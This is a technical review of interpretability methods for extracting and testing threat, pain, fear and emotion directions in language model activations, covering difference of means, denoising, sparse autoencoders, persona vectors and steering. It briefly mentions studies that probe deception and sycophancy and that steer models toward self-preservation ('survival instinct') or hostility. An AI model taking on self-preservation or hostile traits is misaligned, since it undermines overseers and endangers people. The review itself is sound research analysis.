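Cross-validation tests each layer's direction on sentences that weren't used to compute it. The researcher splits the sentences into, say, five parts, computes the direction from four of them, measures the AUROC on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The researcher then chooses the layer with the highest average AUROC. Both members of a matched pair should be in the same part, as Bajwa and Poesio arranged, and so should sentences that share a template. Otherwise, the test sentences are near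 copies of those used to compute the direction.

Tagliabue and colleagues used this procedure for each model and each version of their dataset, then recomputed the direction at the chosen layer from all 200 sentences. For the free version, the final pain direction had an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.00 on the sentences used to compute it. The estimate from held-out sentences was 0.91 to 1.00, so memorizing particular sentences explains very little of the separation.

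Abdurahman and colleagues computed their threat directions at every layer. The separation between threats and controls was modest in early layers and grew in later ones. They argue that the model must be tracking the type of threat instead of surface form, since the vignettes have similar length, structure and grammar. This is plausible, but differences in vocabulary could still contribute to the separation. Their main results come from the last layer, where the activation feeds directly into the unembedding, so a projection there may partly reflect the model's next-word predictions.

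The best layer for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering. Bajwa and Poesio used cross-validation to choose the layer for detection, and chose the layers for steering by measuring how much adding the direction changed the model's judgment of a text.

| Behavior | Best layer for detection | AUROC in cross-validation | Best block for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 11–15 |
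| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | 6–10 |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | 6–10 |

The researchers suggest that more complex properties become detectable at later layers. Detecting deception involved a simple contrast and a median of six tokens per text, while detecting high stakes required assessing a situation over a median of 58 tokens. This explanation is a guess, since it is based on only three behaviors in one model.

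Reporting only the best layer can also suggest more precision than the data support. For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so choosing layer 12 over layer 18 was nearly arbitrary. A claim that a model represents threat "at layer 20" may likewise rest on a very small difference between neighboring layers. Plotting the score for every layer would show whether it does.

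Tagliabue and colleagues also extracted the pain direction at one layer and steered at another. At the extraction layer, the vector was only about a tenth as long as the activations, and they judged that adding it so late would have no effect. They steered at an earlier layer, where the vector was about 0.6 times as long as the activations.

### Removing what varies among the controls

A difference of means can pick up variation unrelated to the concept. In the example with four texts, the second number in v = (3, −1, 0) is negative because one control happens to have a high value there. Two controls are too few to tell whether threat lowers that number.

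Tagliabue and colleagues reduce this problem with a step that they call denoising. They run principal component analysis on the control activations, keep the components that together explain 50% of the variance, and remove these components from v:

v′ = v − (u₁ · v) u₁ − … − (uₖ · v) uₖ

They then scale the result to length one. The idea is that a pain direction should not respond to variation that also occurs among neutral sentences, for example in topic or style.

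In the example, the average control is (1, 2, 1). The two controls differ from it by (0, −1, −1) and (0, 1, 1), so they vary only along (0, 1, 1), and a single component explains all of their variance. Scaled to length one, that component is u = (0, 0.71, 0.71). The projection of v on u is −0.71, which multiplied by u gives (0, −0.5, −0.5). Subtracting this from v gives v′ = (3, −0.5, 0.5).

A new activation, (3, 4, 3), equals the first threat text's activation plus three times (0, 1, 1), the way the controls vary. The table gives each activation's projection onto both directions, which are scaled to length one. The cut-off is halfway between the average threat and the average control.

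| Activation | Score on v | Score on v′ |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (3, 1, 0) | 2.53 | 2.76 |
| Threat (5, 1, 2) | 4.43 | 5.03 |
| Control (1, 1, 0) | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Control (1, 3, 2) | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Cut-off | 1.90 | 2.35 |
| New activation (3, 4, 3) | 1.58 | 2.76 |

The original direction classifies the new activation as harmless, while the denoised one classifies it as a threat and gives it the same score as (3, 1, 0). This is an improvement if (0, 1, 1) represents the difference between formal and casual writing, which shouldn't affect the score, but not if it represents how safe the people in the text feel, which should.

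Denoising can remove the concept if the controls differ in how much of it they contain. Suppose the controls were (1, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0) instead. They vary along (1, 0, 0), which is also the main direction in which the threats differ from them. The difference of means would be (2, 0, 1), and denoising would leave only (0, 0, 1). A text could then become far more threatening along the first number without its score changing.

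This could easily happen with real texts. One of Abdurahman and colleagues' friendly controls describes people offering an escort between stops at night, which hints at danger. If many controls hint at danger to different degrees, danger may be among the main components of their variation. The 50% cut-off doesn't follow from the method either, and a higher one removes more of whatever the controls share with the concept. Comparing the results with and without denoising would show how much it affects them.

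In the pain study, the controls include fear and other negative states, so the subtraction and the denoising both tend to remove what pain shares with them. The researchers did this deliberately because they wanted a direction specific to pain. They measured the remaining overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between the free version's pain direction and the fear direction was 0.12. It was 0.58 when they built and denoised both directions with only neutral sentences as controls. Fearful sentences are therefore unsuitable controls for a researcher who wants a direction for everything that makes a situation dangerous.

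### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to find directions without a contrast set. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(A h + a)

h ≈ B f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes most entries of f to zero while keeping the reconstruction close to h. Each column of B is the direction of one feature, and the corresponding entry of f is how active that feature is. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B.

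The training texts need no labels for threat or any other concept. After training, people or language models label a feature by reading texts on which it is active. A researcher could then search the dictionary for "danger" and use the direction of a matching feature. The weakness of this method is that a label may describe something that merely accompanies the feature in the texts the labeler read.

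Tagliabue and colleagues tried selecting individual features before they turned to the difference of means. They ran their pain and control sentences through Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B and made 15 comparisons, such as physical pain against bodily sensations that do not hurt. For each comparison they ranked the features by how much more active they were on one side than the other and took the top 50. They then kept the 110 features that made the top 50 in at least three comparisons.

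None of the 110 features reliably tracked pain, and features labeled "pain and suffering" often encoded something else. The retained features mostly concerned the expression of emotion, general negativity, or situations of escape, injury and recovery. One labeled "the user is expressing a subjective emotional experience" appeared in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Of seven features labeled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one became active, in one or two comparisons. None of the seven became active when the researchers put "I am a human in pain" before the pain sentences.

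All three models nonetheless completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with "Pain", so the information was available to them. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that pain may be spread over several features with other labels, that the autoencoders may fail to isolate its direction, or that the models may have no distinctive representation of pain. Their later success with the difference of means makes it less likely that the models lack such a representation, although a direction that separates pain sentences could combine several representations. The test covers only existing dictionaries for three models, and another dictionary might contain a better feature.

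The check needed pain sentences and controls. A feature dictionary provides directions without a contrast set, but testing whether a feature labeled "danger" responds to danger still requires dangerous texts and similar harmless ones.

Zhao and colleagues combine the two approaches. They compute how active each feature is on average in the positive and negative texts and keep the 1,000 to 10,000 features with the largest differences. They set the rest to zero, reconstruct the activations and compute the direction from the result. This filters out features that are about equally active in both groups, but it keeps any confound that differs strongly between them, so it cannot replace careful controls.

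One experiment compared the filtered and unfiltered directions for steering Llama-3.1-8B on six traits, including a "survival instinct". For that trait, filtering raised the success rate of the difference-of-means direction from 14% to between 18% and 22%, a gain of at most four answers on the 50 test prompts. Filtering slightly lowered the success rate for refusal, and with logistic regression it lowered the survival-instinct rate at three of four settings. These results make filtering worth trying for a threat direction but give little reason to expect a large gain.

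### Persona vectors

The methods above start from texts written about a danger or a feeling, whereas a persona vector is computed from the model's own answers under opposed instructions. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed the method for traits such as sycophancy and evil, and *Survive at All Costs* uses it for self-preservation.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, describe the steps for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. They wrote a description of altruistic responses and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 50 moral dilemmas, about matters such as giving to charity or helping a coworker. The model answered each dilemma under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be selfish. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. The researchers kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the selfish one scored below 50. They then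 ran the answers through Qwen again, averaged the activations over each answer's tokens and took the average difference between the paired answers:

v = (1/|S|) Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

Here S is the set of pairs that passed the filter, and P and N are the averaged activations for the altruistic and selfish answers. Sun and Zhang computed the direction at all 28 layers and used layer 20, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret.

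The estimator is the ordinary difference of means, but the source of the texts is new, as is the filter that removes answers that ignored the instruction. Other studies vary the details. *Neural Transparency* (2025) uses five pairs of opposed system prompts and 400 answers, and averages the two groups separately instead of matching answers. *Persona Matters* (2026) also keeps only answers that the rater finds coherent, so that garbled text does not affect the direction. It computes three versions of each vector, from the average over the prompt, the last token of the prompt, and the average over the answer. Its experiments use the version averaged over the answer.

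The method does not require a model trained to follow instructions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) applies it to two base models, with 20 prompts and five ways of inducing each persona. Because base models are not trained when to stop, the study cuts every answer off after 64 tokens. It samples ten answers per prompt and discards those that score too low on coherence or the persona.

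Unlike the fear direction in the pain study, a persona vector for fear would separate answers written fearfully from answers written fearlessly, whatever the question was about. A model can write fearfully about a picnic and calmly about a bomb, so the projection may not indicate whether the model has detected any danger. The hostility direction of Abdurahman and colleagues also comes from opposed instructions and has the same limitation as a measure of threat, but it suits their purpose of predicting hostile behavior.

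The rating model is another source of error. If it rates answers higher for dramatic language, the vector will partly represent dramatic language. Sun and Zhang used the same model to filter the answers and to judge the effects of steering, and they acknowledge that this may be circular.

The model's ordinary behavior may not be halfway between its behavior under the two opposed instructions. With no instruction, Qwen's answers had about the same altruism ratings and projections as its answers under instructions to be selfish. Sun and Zhang suggest that the model may be self-interested by default or that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism in its activations. A fear vector could have the same problem if the model writes fearlessly by default. Comparing the answers under each instruction with uninstructed answers would reveal this.

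### How many examples a stable direction needs

Another sample of texts would give a slightly different direction. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves how this variation depends on the number of controls. If the concept texts stay fixed and a researcher draws N controls at random, the total variance of the difference of means is the total variance of a single control activation divided by N. Four times as many controls therefore halve the typical error. When the n concept texts are also a random sample, they contribute a term of the same form:

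total variance of v = S⁺/n + S⁻/N

S⁺ and S⁻ are the total variances of the concept and control activations. Because the terms are added together, a thousand control examples cannot make up for having only ten threat examples. Matched pairs need fewer examples because whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out.

The number of pairs needed depends on the concept. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun measured this for 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behavior and attitudes, using layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each dataset, he computed a reference direction from 500 pairs and compared it with directions computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, drawing 25 subsets of each size. For most datasets, the cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. He used 250 pairs in his other experiments.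 The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference, which raises the similarity, so directions from two independent samples would agree somewhat less.

Steering can work with fewer examples. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after researchers have removed many of their weights. A direction computed from 50 examples per group worked about as well as one computed from 100 or from the full set. In one such model, steering raised the share of completed answers on a programming test from 34.2% to between 52.9% and 57.6%, depending on the number of examples. A somewhat inaccurate direction can evidently still have most of its effect. Measurement needs a more accurate direction, because any error in it directly affects every score.

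A longer difference vector does not necessarily steer better. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the dataset grew, while steering improved. The variance formula explains why the difference shrank. On average, the squared length of v is the squared length of the true difference plus the total variance, so random error lengthens a direction computed from a few examples.

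By these standards, Abdurahman and colleagues use a reasonable number of examples for their threat directions, with 120 vignettes in each category. Tagliabue and colleagues compute the fear direction in their pain study from 20 fear sentences and 20 neutral ones. If the sentences vary about as much as the vignettes do, the fear direction has six times the variance of the threat directions. Tagliabue and colleagues average many of their results over 25 models, but every model received the same sentences, so a peculiarity of those sentences could affect all 25 models and remain in the average.

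A simple check is to split the texts at random, compute a direction from each half and measure the cosine similarity between the two directions. A low value means the direction depends heavily on which texts were used. A high value rules out only random error, because a confound such as the friendly tone of the controls would be present in both halves.

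## Whether threat is one direction or several

All kinds of danger could share one direction in a model's activations, or each could have its own. Threat might also have no direction of its own, and what looks like one might be only a mixture of unpleasantness and intensity. Researchers look for evidence by measuring how well a direction separates two groups of texts and the angles between directions for different concepts. Both measurements depend heavily on the texts used for comparison.

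### Realistic and symbolic threats

Abdurahman and colleagues report separation as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d can be converted to an AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table gives the last-layer results for held-out vignettes, with AUROCs calculated from this formula.

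| Groups compared | Direction used | d | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threats and their friendly controls | Realistic threat | 2.90 | 0.98 |
| Symbolic threats and their friendly controls | Symbolic threat | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Symbolic and realistic threats | Symbolic minus realistic | 3.95 | Over 0.99 |

Realistic threats hardly overlap with their controls, whereas a random symbolic threat scores below a random control about one time in five. These values of d are not comparable with effects in people, for which psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large, because the vignettes in each category follow the same few structures. Their scores therefore vary little, which makes s small and d large. The same difference in means would give a smaller d in ordinary writing.

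Activations tend to get longer with depth, which widens both the raw gap between two groups' scores and the spread within each group. Because d measures the gap relative to that spread, longer activations alone cannot explain why separation grew in later layers.

The researchers take the d of 3.95 as evidence that the model represents the two types of threat separately. But suppose that activations are additive and that the model has a single component for danger:

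realistic threat = danger + material topic

symbolic threat = danger + cultural topic

symbolic − realistic = cultural topic − material topic

Contrasting two kinds of threat cancels out the danger they share. A model with one direction for every threat, or with none at all, could therefore produce the same result, as long as it distinguishes blocked subway entrances from banned chants. The friendly controls make this easy to check. The contrast is measuring topic if it separates a volunteer escort service from a banner honoring a group's meditation about as well as it separates the threats.

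The statements that the researchers gave their simulated characters partly control for topic, because each has two clauses about safety and money and two about values and traditions. The conditions differ in which clauses assert a threat and which deny one. On the contrast between types, statements asserting only a symbolic threat differed from those asserting only a realistic one by a d of 0.96, or an AUROC of about 0.75. The distance between the two sets of scores was 0.30, compared with 1.66 for the vignettes. Topic probably explains much of the drop, although the statements also differ from the vignettes in format. The remaining difference may partly reflect how the statements end, because the researchers read the activation at the last token. In the published examples, the symbolic-only statements end by asserting a threat and the realistic-only ones by denying one.

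Scores on the separate threat directions are better evidence for a distinction because each direction comes from threats and controls on the same topic.

| Statements | Realistic-threat direction | Symbolic-threat direction |
|---|---|---|
| Deny both threats | −0.64 | −1.28 |
| Assert only the direction's own type | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Assert both threats | 0.92 | 0.29 |

Asserting a direction's own type of threat instead of denying it raises the score by 1.26 on the realistic direction and 1.28 on the symbolic one. Also asserting the other type adds 0.30 and 0.29, about a quarter as much. Each direction responds mainly to its own type and a little to the other. This would be expected if the two types share a component and each also has its own, but the shared component could be an unpleasant tone instead of danger.

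The characters' own answers separated the types much more sharply. When asked to rate how threatened they felt on a seven-point scale, they gave ratings near 7 for the type of threat that the statements asserted and near 1 for the type that the statements denied. The model can evidently distinguish the two types, although it may have done so by repeating the statements, which were still in its prompt.

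The published scores for the symbolic direction contradict each other. The friendly controls average −1.75, and the distance between their scores and those of the symbolic threats is 0.65. A difference in means cannot exceed this distance, so the symbolic threats average at most −1.10. The unrelated scenes, such as a man looking at a bus timetable, have a higher listed average of 0.14. Yet the paper also reports that the symbolic threats score above the unrelated scenes, with a d of 2.65. A missing minus sign cannot explain this, because −0.14 is still higher than −1.10. If the listed averages are right, the direction scores unrelated scenes higher on average than symbolic threats, such as a petition to ban a group's chant, and its score means little outside scenes about groups.

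Abdurahman and colleagues also scored the statements on their hostility direction, derived from the model's own hostile and non-hostile responses. This direction separated the threat statements from the denials better than the threat directions did. For symbolic threats, d was 6.38 on the hostility direction and 2.91 on the symbolic one. For realistic threats, it was 3.89 on the hostility direction and 3.45 on the realistic one. They interpret this as a link from perceived threat to hostility. The same pattern could arise if all three directions partly measured whether a text is unpleasant or reassuring. Comparing the angles between the three directions would help distinguish these explanations.

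### Why "distinct from fear" depends on the baseline

Tagliabue and colleagues made such comparisons for pain, fear and other negative states. Their method separated the free sentences and also those written to a rigid template, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.98 across the 25 models, or 0.85 to 0.94 on held-out sentences. A high AUROC shows that pain differs from the controls in some way, but not how much the two have in common.

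The researchers calculated cosine similarities between the directions under three baselines. In the main one, they measured pain against all five kinds of control, but the other states only against neutral sentences. In the second, they measured every direction against neutral sentences, and in the third, against the pooled controls. "Negative emotion" here means mainly anger and disgust.

| Pair of directions | Main method | All against neutral | All against pooled controls |
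|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and fear | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Pain and negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Fear and negative emotion | 0.68 | 0.66 | Not reported |
| Free and rigid versions of pain | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

Pain is almost at right angles to fear in the first column and clearly related to it in the second. A simple derivation shows how the baseline can cause this. Put neutral text at the origin. Let c be what pain and fear share, such as unpleasantness, and let a and b be what is particular to each. All three vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other:

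pain = c + a

fear = c + b

The cosine is the dot product divided by the two lengths, which are both √2. Only the product of c with itself is not zero:

cos(pain, fear) = (c + a) · (c + b) / (√2 × √2) = 1/2

Now measure pain against fear instead of neutral text. The shared part cancels:

pain − fear = a − b

cos(pain − fear, fear) = (a − b) · (c + b) / (√2 × √2) = −1/2

The angle has gone from 60 to 120 degrees, although nothing in the model has changed.

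In the main method, fear is only one of five controls, so the effect should be smaller. Suppose that negative emotion is c + d, bad states of the world are c + e, painless bodily sensation is s, and neutral text is still zero, with all the letters again at right angles and of length one. The average control is then 0.6c + 0.2(b + d + e + s), and subtracting it from pain gives:

0.4c + a − 0.2(b + d + e + s)

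The length of this vector is √1.32, and its dot product with fear is 0.4 − 0.2:

cos = 0.2 / (√1.32 × √2) ≈ 0.12

The toy model comes close to the measured value under all three baselines.

| Baseline | Pain and fear in the toy model | Pain and fear as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text for both | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Pooled controls for pain, neutral text for fear | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Pooled controls for both | 0.11 | 0.08 |

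The exact match in the second row is partly luck, because the toy model leaves out denoising and gives every pair of negative states the same overlap. But the toy model does show that a cosine of 0.12 is compatible with a large shared component. Tagliabue and colleagues also conclude that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion.

A claim that pain is "distinct from fear" is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Measuring both against neutral text shows how similar the change from calm to pain is to the change from calm to fear. Measuring pain against pooled controls instead isolates what distinguishes it from related states.

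Mixing baselines also makes scores harder to compare. In the toy model, the fear direction keeps all of c, but the pain direction keeps only 0.4c. An unpleasant text therefore scores about twice as high on fear as on pain, even if nobody in it is afraid. This may matter in practice. In the study, conversations in which a user was suffering, for example from grief, abuse or a broken arm, averaged 0.38 standard deviations above the mean on the fear direction, while those in which the user mistreated or threatened the model averaged 0.16. Much of the users' suffering had already happened, so the fear direction seems to respond to distress as well as to possible harm.

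The neutral baseline also gives a clue to what pain and fear share. Both are closer to negative emotion than to each other. One can estimate how similar they would be after removing the negative-emotion direction from each:

(0.58 − 0.77 × 0.66) / √((1 − 0.77²) × (1 − 0.66²)) ≈ 0.15

This is approximate because the cosines are averages over 23 models, but it suggests that most of what pain and fear have in common is also present in anger and disgust, which makes general unpleasantness a better explanation for the overlap than danger. About 56% of the fear direction's squared length would remain after the same removal. That remainder could represent threat, but with only 20 fear sentences, a good deal of it could also come from the sentences' topics and random error.

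### Emotions arranged by valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are). Fear and anger are unpleasant and high in arousal, while sadness is unpleasant but lower in arousal. In 1980, James Russell proposed that emotions form a circle on these two axes.

The study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 led by Sofroniew found a similar arrangement. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) describes its method. The researchers used 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions, averaged the model's activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. Of the main directions in which the 171 resulting vectors varied, the first explained about 27% of the variance and the second about 14%. Across the 45 emotions with human ratings, the first direction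 correlated with pleasantness at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66.

Hollowell repeated this with Gemma 2 27B, a base model from another developer. He had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new stories to the same design and changed only the model that processed them.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the first component | About 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance explained by the second component | About 14% | 13.4% |
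| Correlation of the first with pleasantness | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second with arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 |

The arrangement is therefore not unique to Claude or to models trained as assistants. But Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because it appeared as a distinct second component only in the later layers and with the full list of emotions.

The length of Hollowell's list also explains an apparent disagreement with Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), who computed directions for 27 emotions against neutral text in Llama 3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. In Llama, the first component correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal at more than 0.54. When Hollowell reduced his list to 27 randomly chosen emotions, the second component no longer corresponded to arousal in two-thirds of the samples.

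Sun and colleagues recovered arousal in Llama by combining several components, which raised the correlation to 0.87 for arousal and 0.97 for valence. A regression on several components can fit 27 emotions closely, so new items are a harder test. When the team projected 44,728 single words onto the resulting axes, the scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They suggest that arousal depends on context, which a single word lacks. For example, "knife" may be unpleasant on its own, but how alarming it is depends on who is holding it.

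*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) reports that emotions are arranged in a V instead of a circle. Choi and Weber trained a classifier for every pair of emotions and used its accuracy as the distance between the two. In Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, neutral text lay near the point of the V, with pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant ones along the other. Arousal rises along both arms, so text further along the unpleasant arm is also more intense. A direction that measures only unpleasantness could therefore be hard to distinguish from one that measures both unpleasantness and arousal.

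### Whether two axes are enough

If valence and arousal accounted for everything, a model could not distinguish fear from an equally unpleasant and intense state of anger. Choi and Weber found variance spread over many more than two dimensions. They used the participation ratio, where λ stands for the variance along each dimension:

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Two equally important dimensions would give a ratio of 2. The ratio was about 17 for Gemma-2-9B and 9 to 14 for Mistral-7B. But the researchers' measure of distance between emotions tends to produce high ratios. In Gemma, the classifiers' average accuracy was above 0.9 at every layer, so most emotions were almost equally far apart. Twenty points at exactly equal distances need 19 dimensions, whatever the points represent. Noise also adds dimensions, as the researchers acknowledge.

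The results for Gemma 2 27B are better evidence for additional structure. The first two components explain only 40% of the variance between emotions. When Hollowell sorted the full vectors into ten clusters, fear and anger fell into separate clusters. The fear cluster had 29 members and the anger cluster had 17, and both kept a stable core when he reran the clustering from other random starting points. Both also resembled clusters in the original study. The vectors for *afraid* and *scared* had a cosine similarity of 0.987.

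Dominance, or how much control a person feels, could explain part of the difference. The human ratings that both studies used include it as a third dimension, and a frightened person usually feels less in control than an angry one. The third component in Gemma explains 11.6% of the variance, almost as much as the second, and Hollowell proposes testing whether this third component corresponds to dominance. If so, a direction for fear might represent something like "unpleasant, intense and beyond one's control".

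The valence axis may partly represent fear. In Gemma, the first component runs from *optimistic*, *kind* and *cheerful* to *terrified*, *hysterical* and *frightened*. Its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness is 0.72, so those ratings account for about half of its variation, and one could also read the axis as running from safety to danger. The choice of emotions may contribute, since the list has many words for fear, which gives fear more influence over the first component. Removing this component from a threat direction could therefore remove part of the threat representation.

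Much of the similarity within the fear cluster could also come from words that often appear in stories about frightened people. Hollowell applied the same method to Gemma's input vectors, before any layer had processed the stories, and the cosine similarity between *afraid* and *scared* was already 0.96. The first component correlated with pleasantness at 0.48. Arousal correlated at only 0.18, so most of the arousal axis depends on later processing.

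The strongest activations in other texts fit this explanation. Hollowell took 16 fear vectors and found the 20 passages in which each was most active. These 320 entries contained only 72 distinct peaks, and he compares the group to a single detector for a racing heart. A racing heart is a sign of fear rather than danger, so a direction extracted from such stories might miss a gas leak that nobody in the text has noticed.

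### A test for threat

The threat and fear texts also differ from their controls in tone, so the main comparisons do not show whether the directions measure more than unpleasantness and intensity. A better test would use texts that describe danger calmly or safe situations with strong emotion, as in these invented examples.

| Tone | Danger ahead | No danger ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | The gas has no smell, and the children are asleep. | The cat has no collar, and the children are asleep. |
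| Unpleasant and intense | A man is breaking down our door with an axe! | They have burned every letter my mother wrote me! |

A direction for unpleasant intensity should score the burned letters higher than the gas leak, and a direction for threat should do the opposite. The axe sentence should score high on both, so it cannot distinguish them. People would need to rate a larger set of such texts for valence and arousal, because a reader who thinks about the sleeping children may not find the gas sentence calm.

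A researcher could also remove valence and arousal directly, using directions V and A computed from texts without danger, such as descriptions of joy, grief, disgust and boredom. After adjusting V and A to be at right angles to each other, the researcher removes them from the threat direction, as denoising removes components, leaving a new direction t′. The researcher then tests whether adding the score on t′ to the scores on V and A improves the detection of danger in new texts. If it does not, this threat direction adds nothing useful to "unpleasant and intense" for those texts. An improvement could still come from topic, so a direction extracted from conflicts between groups should also be tested on floods, illnesses and falls, with controls on the same subjects.

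Repeating this for every pair of dangers would show whether threat is one direction or several. If the direction for each kind of danger also detects all the others, they share a common component, but if it detects only its own kind, the model probably represents them separately. An intermediate result seems most likely, because in the existing data the directions for realistic and symbolic threats each responded to the other type about a quarter as strongly as to their own.

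## What happens when the direction is added or removed

A model could have a clear threat direction that has no effect on what it writes. Researchers test for this by steering along the direction or ablating it.

### Choosing layers, tokens and strength

Researchers must choose the layers and tokens at which to add the steering vector, and how strongly to add it. Abdurahman and colleagues (threat between groups), Tagliabue and colleagues (pain), and Bajwa and Poesio (a comparison of probes) made different choices.

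| Study | Layers | Tokens | One unit of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat between groups | A few upper layers | Every token | A vector of length one |
| Pain (button task) | One layer | Every new token of prompt and answer | About 0.6 times the length of an activation |
| Comparison of probes | Five neighboring layers | Prompt and answer, or only a transcript that the model judges | The gap between the two groups' means |

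In the first study, a strength of 2 adds a vector of length 2 at each steered layer. Such strengths aren't comparable across models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine models along several emotions at similar strengths. Steering toward hostility raised the activation for hostility by 18 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 3,752 in a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. The study attributes much of this variation to how strongly a model's activations all point in the same direction, rather than to how strongly it represents emotions.

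Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, makes steering strengths easier to compare by stating them relative to the average length of the activations, as Ferrara does.

Bajwa and Poesio instead define one unit as the gap between the average control and the average threat in the contrast set, measured along the direction being added. One unit of the difference of means moves the average control exactly onto the average threat. In the earlier example with four texts, (1, 2, 1) + (3, −1, 0) = (4, 1, 1). One unit of any other direction only gives the average control the same score along that direction as the average threat. In the same example, one unit of the logistic regression direction adds (3, 0, 0), which gives (4, 2, 1). This unit also depends on the texts, since dramatic threats lie further from their controls than mild ones.

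Whichever of these units researchers use, they still have to choose a strength, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that they mostly tune it ad hoc. Tagliabue and colleagues, for example, used automatic text checks and Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge to look for a range that was strong enough to have an effect but still left the replies coherent. They therefore report effects at a favorable strength.

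### Why strong steering produces nonsense

Most current models rescale the residual stream before each block reads it. Adding a long vector therefore shrinks everything else. If v is at right angles to the activation h and the added vector is s times as long as h, the two components have these lengths after rescaling to a total length of one:

original activation: 1 / √(1 + s²)

added vector: s / √(1 + s²)

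The table applies this to the pain study, where a coefficient of 1 corresponds to s = 0.6.

| Coefficient | s | Original activation | Added vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Adding the direction at high strength makes the activations for all tokens alike, whatever the prompt. The activations then carry little information about what the model has already written, which may be why it keeps producing the same words.

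The final step of the model adds to the problem. Ignoring the rescaling, steering at the last layer changes the score of word i to

scoreᵢ = Wᵢ · h + c (Wᵢ · v)

where Wᵢ is that word's row of the unembedding. Suppose the model can write only "table" or "hurt", that "table" leads by 5 points, and that each unit of steering moves "hurt" up by 2 points relative to "table". The probability of "hurt" is then σ(2c − 5), which is 5% at a strength of 1, 50% at 2.5 and 95% at 4. Beyond that, "hurt" wins almost regardless of the preceding text.

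This example also shows how steering can seem to have no effect below a threshold and then dominate the output above it. Tagliabue and colleagues observed such thresholds in several models and speculate that they reflect a gate like the one in biological pain processing. The softmax function alone could produce a threshold, so the observation is weak evidence for a gate.

Abdurahman and colleagues give examples of the breakdown at a strength of 5 along the realistic-threat direction. When asked how it would respond to seeing a member of the other group in a grocery store, the model wrote threat-related fragments such as "escal escal escal" and "survival" in place of an answer about the store.

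### Hostility and threat in everyday encounters

For their main steering experiment, Abdurahman and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios about everyday encounters between members of Group A and Group B. In one, somebody from Group B bumps into you and apologizes. They used 20 scenarios to compute the hostility direction and the other 20 to test it. GPT-4o rated the model's responses from 1 (not hostile) to 5 (extremely hostile), with 3 meaning mildly hostile.

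| Direction | Subtracted (−2) | No steering | Added (+2) | Cohen's d, added against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.40 | 1.63 | 4.44 | 5.22 |
| Realistic threat | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.59 | 0.55 |
| Symbolic threat | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.70 | 0.78 |

Adding the hostility direction changed the model's responses drastically. When a member of Group B kept talking during a movie, the unsteered model proposed asking politely for quiet, while the steered model proposed using a taser. When the model was steered along either threat direction, the average response was still rated well below mildly hostile. Subtracting a direction changed the ratings little, but they were already close to the minimum.

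In this experiment, Abdurahman and colleagues computed the threat directions from the statements that tell the simulated characters whether to feel threatened, not from the vignettes about blocked subway entrances and banned chants. They suggest that the effects were small because steering carries over information from those statements, which partly overwrites the encounter the model is supposed to respond to.

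There are at least two other possible reasons. The hostility direction comes from the model's own hostile replies to encounters of the same kind, so adding it pushes the model fairly directly toward writing another one. A threat direction represents something the model has read, and the model would still have to respond with hostility. The researchers also chose the steered layers for how well they separated hostile from non-hostile replies, and other layers might suit the threat directions better.

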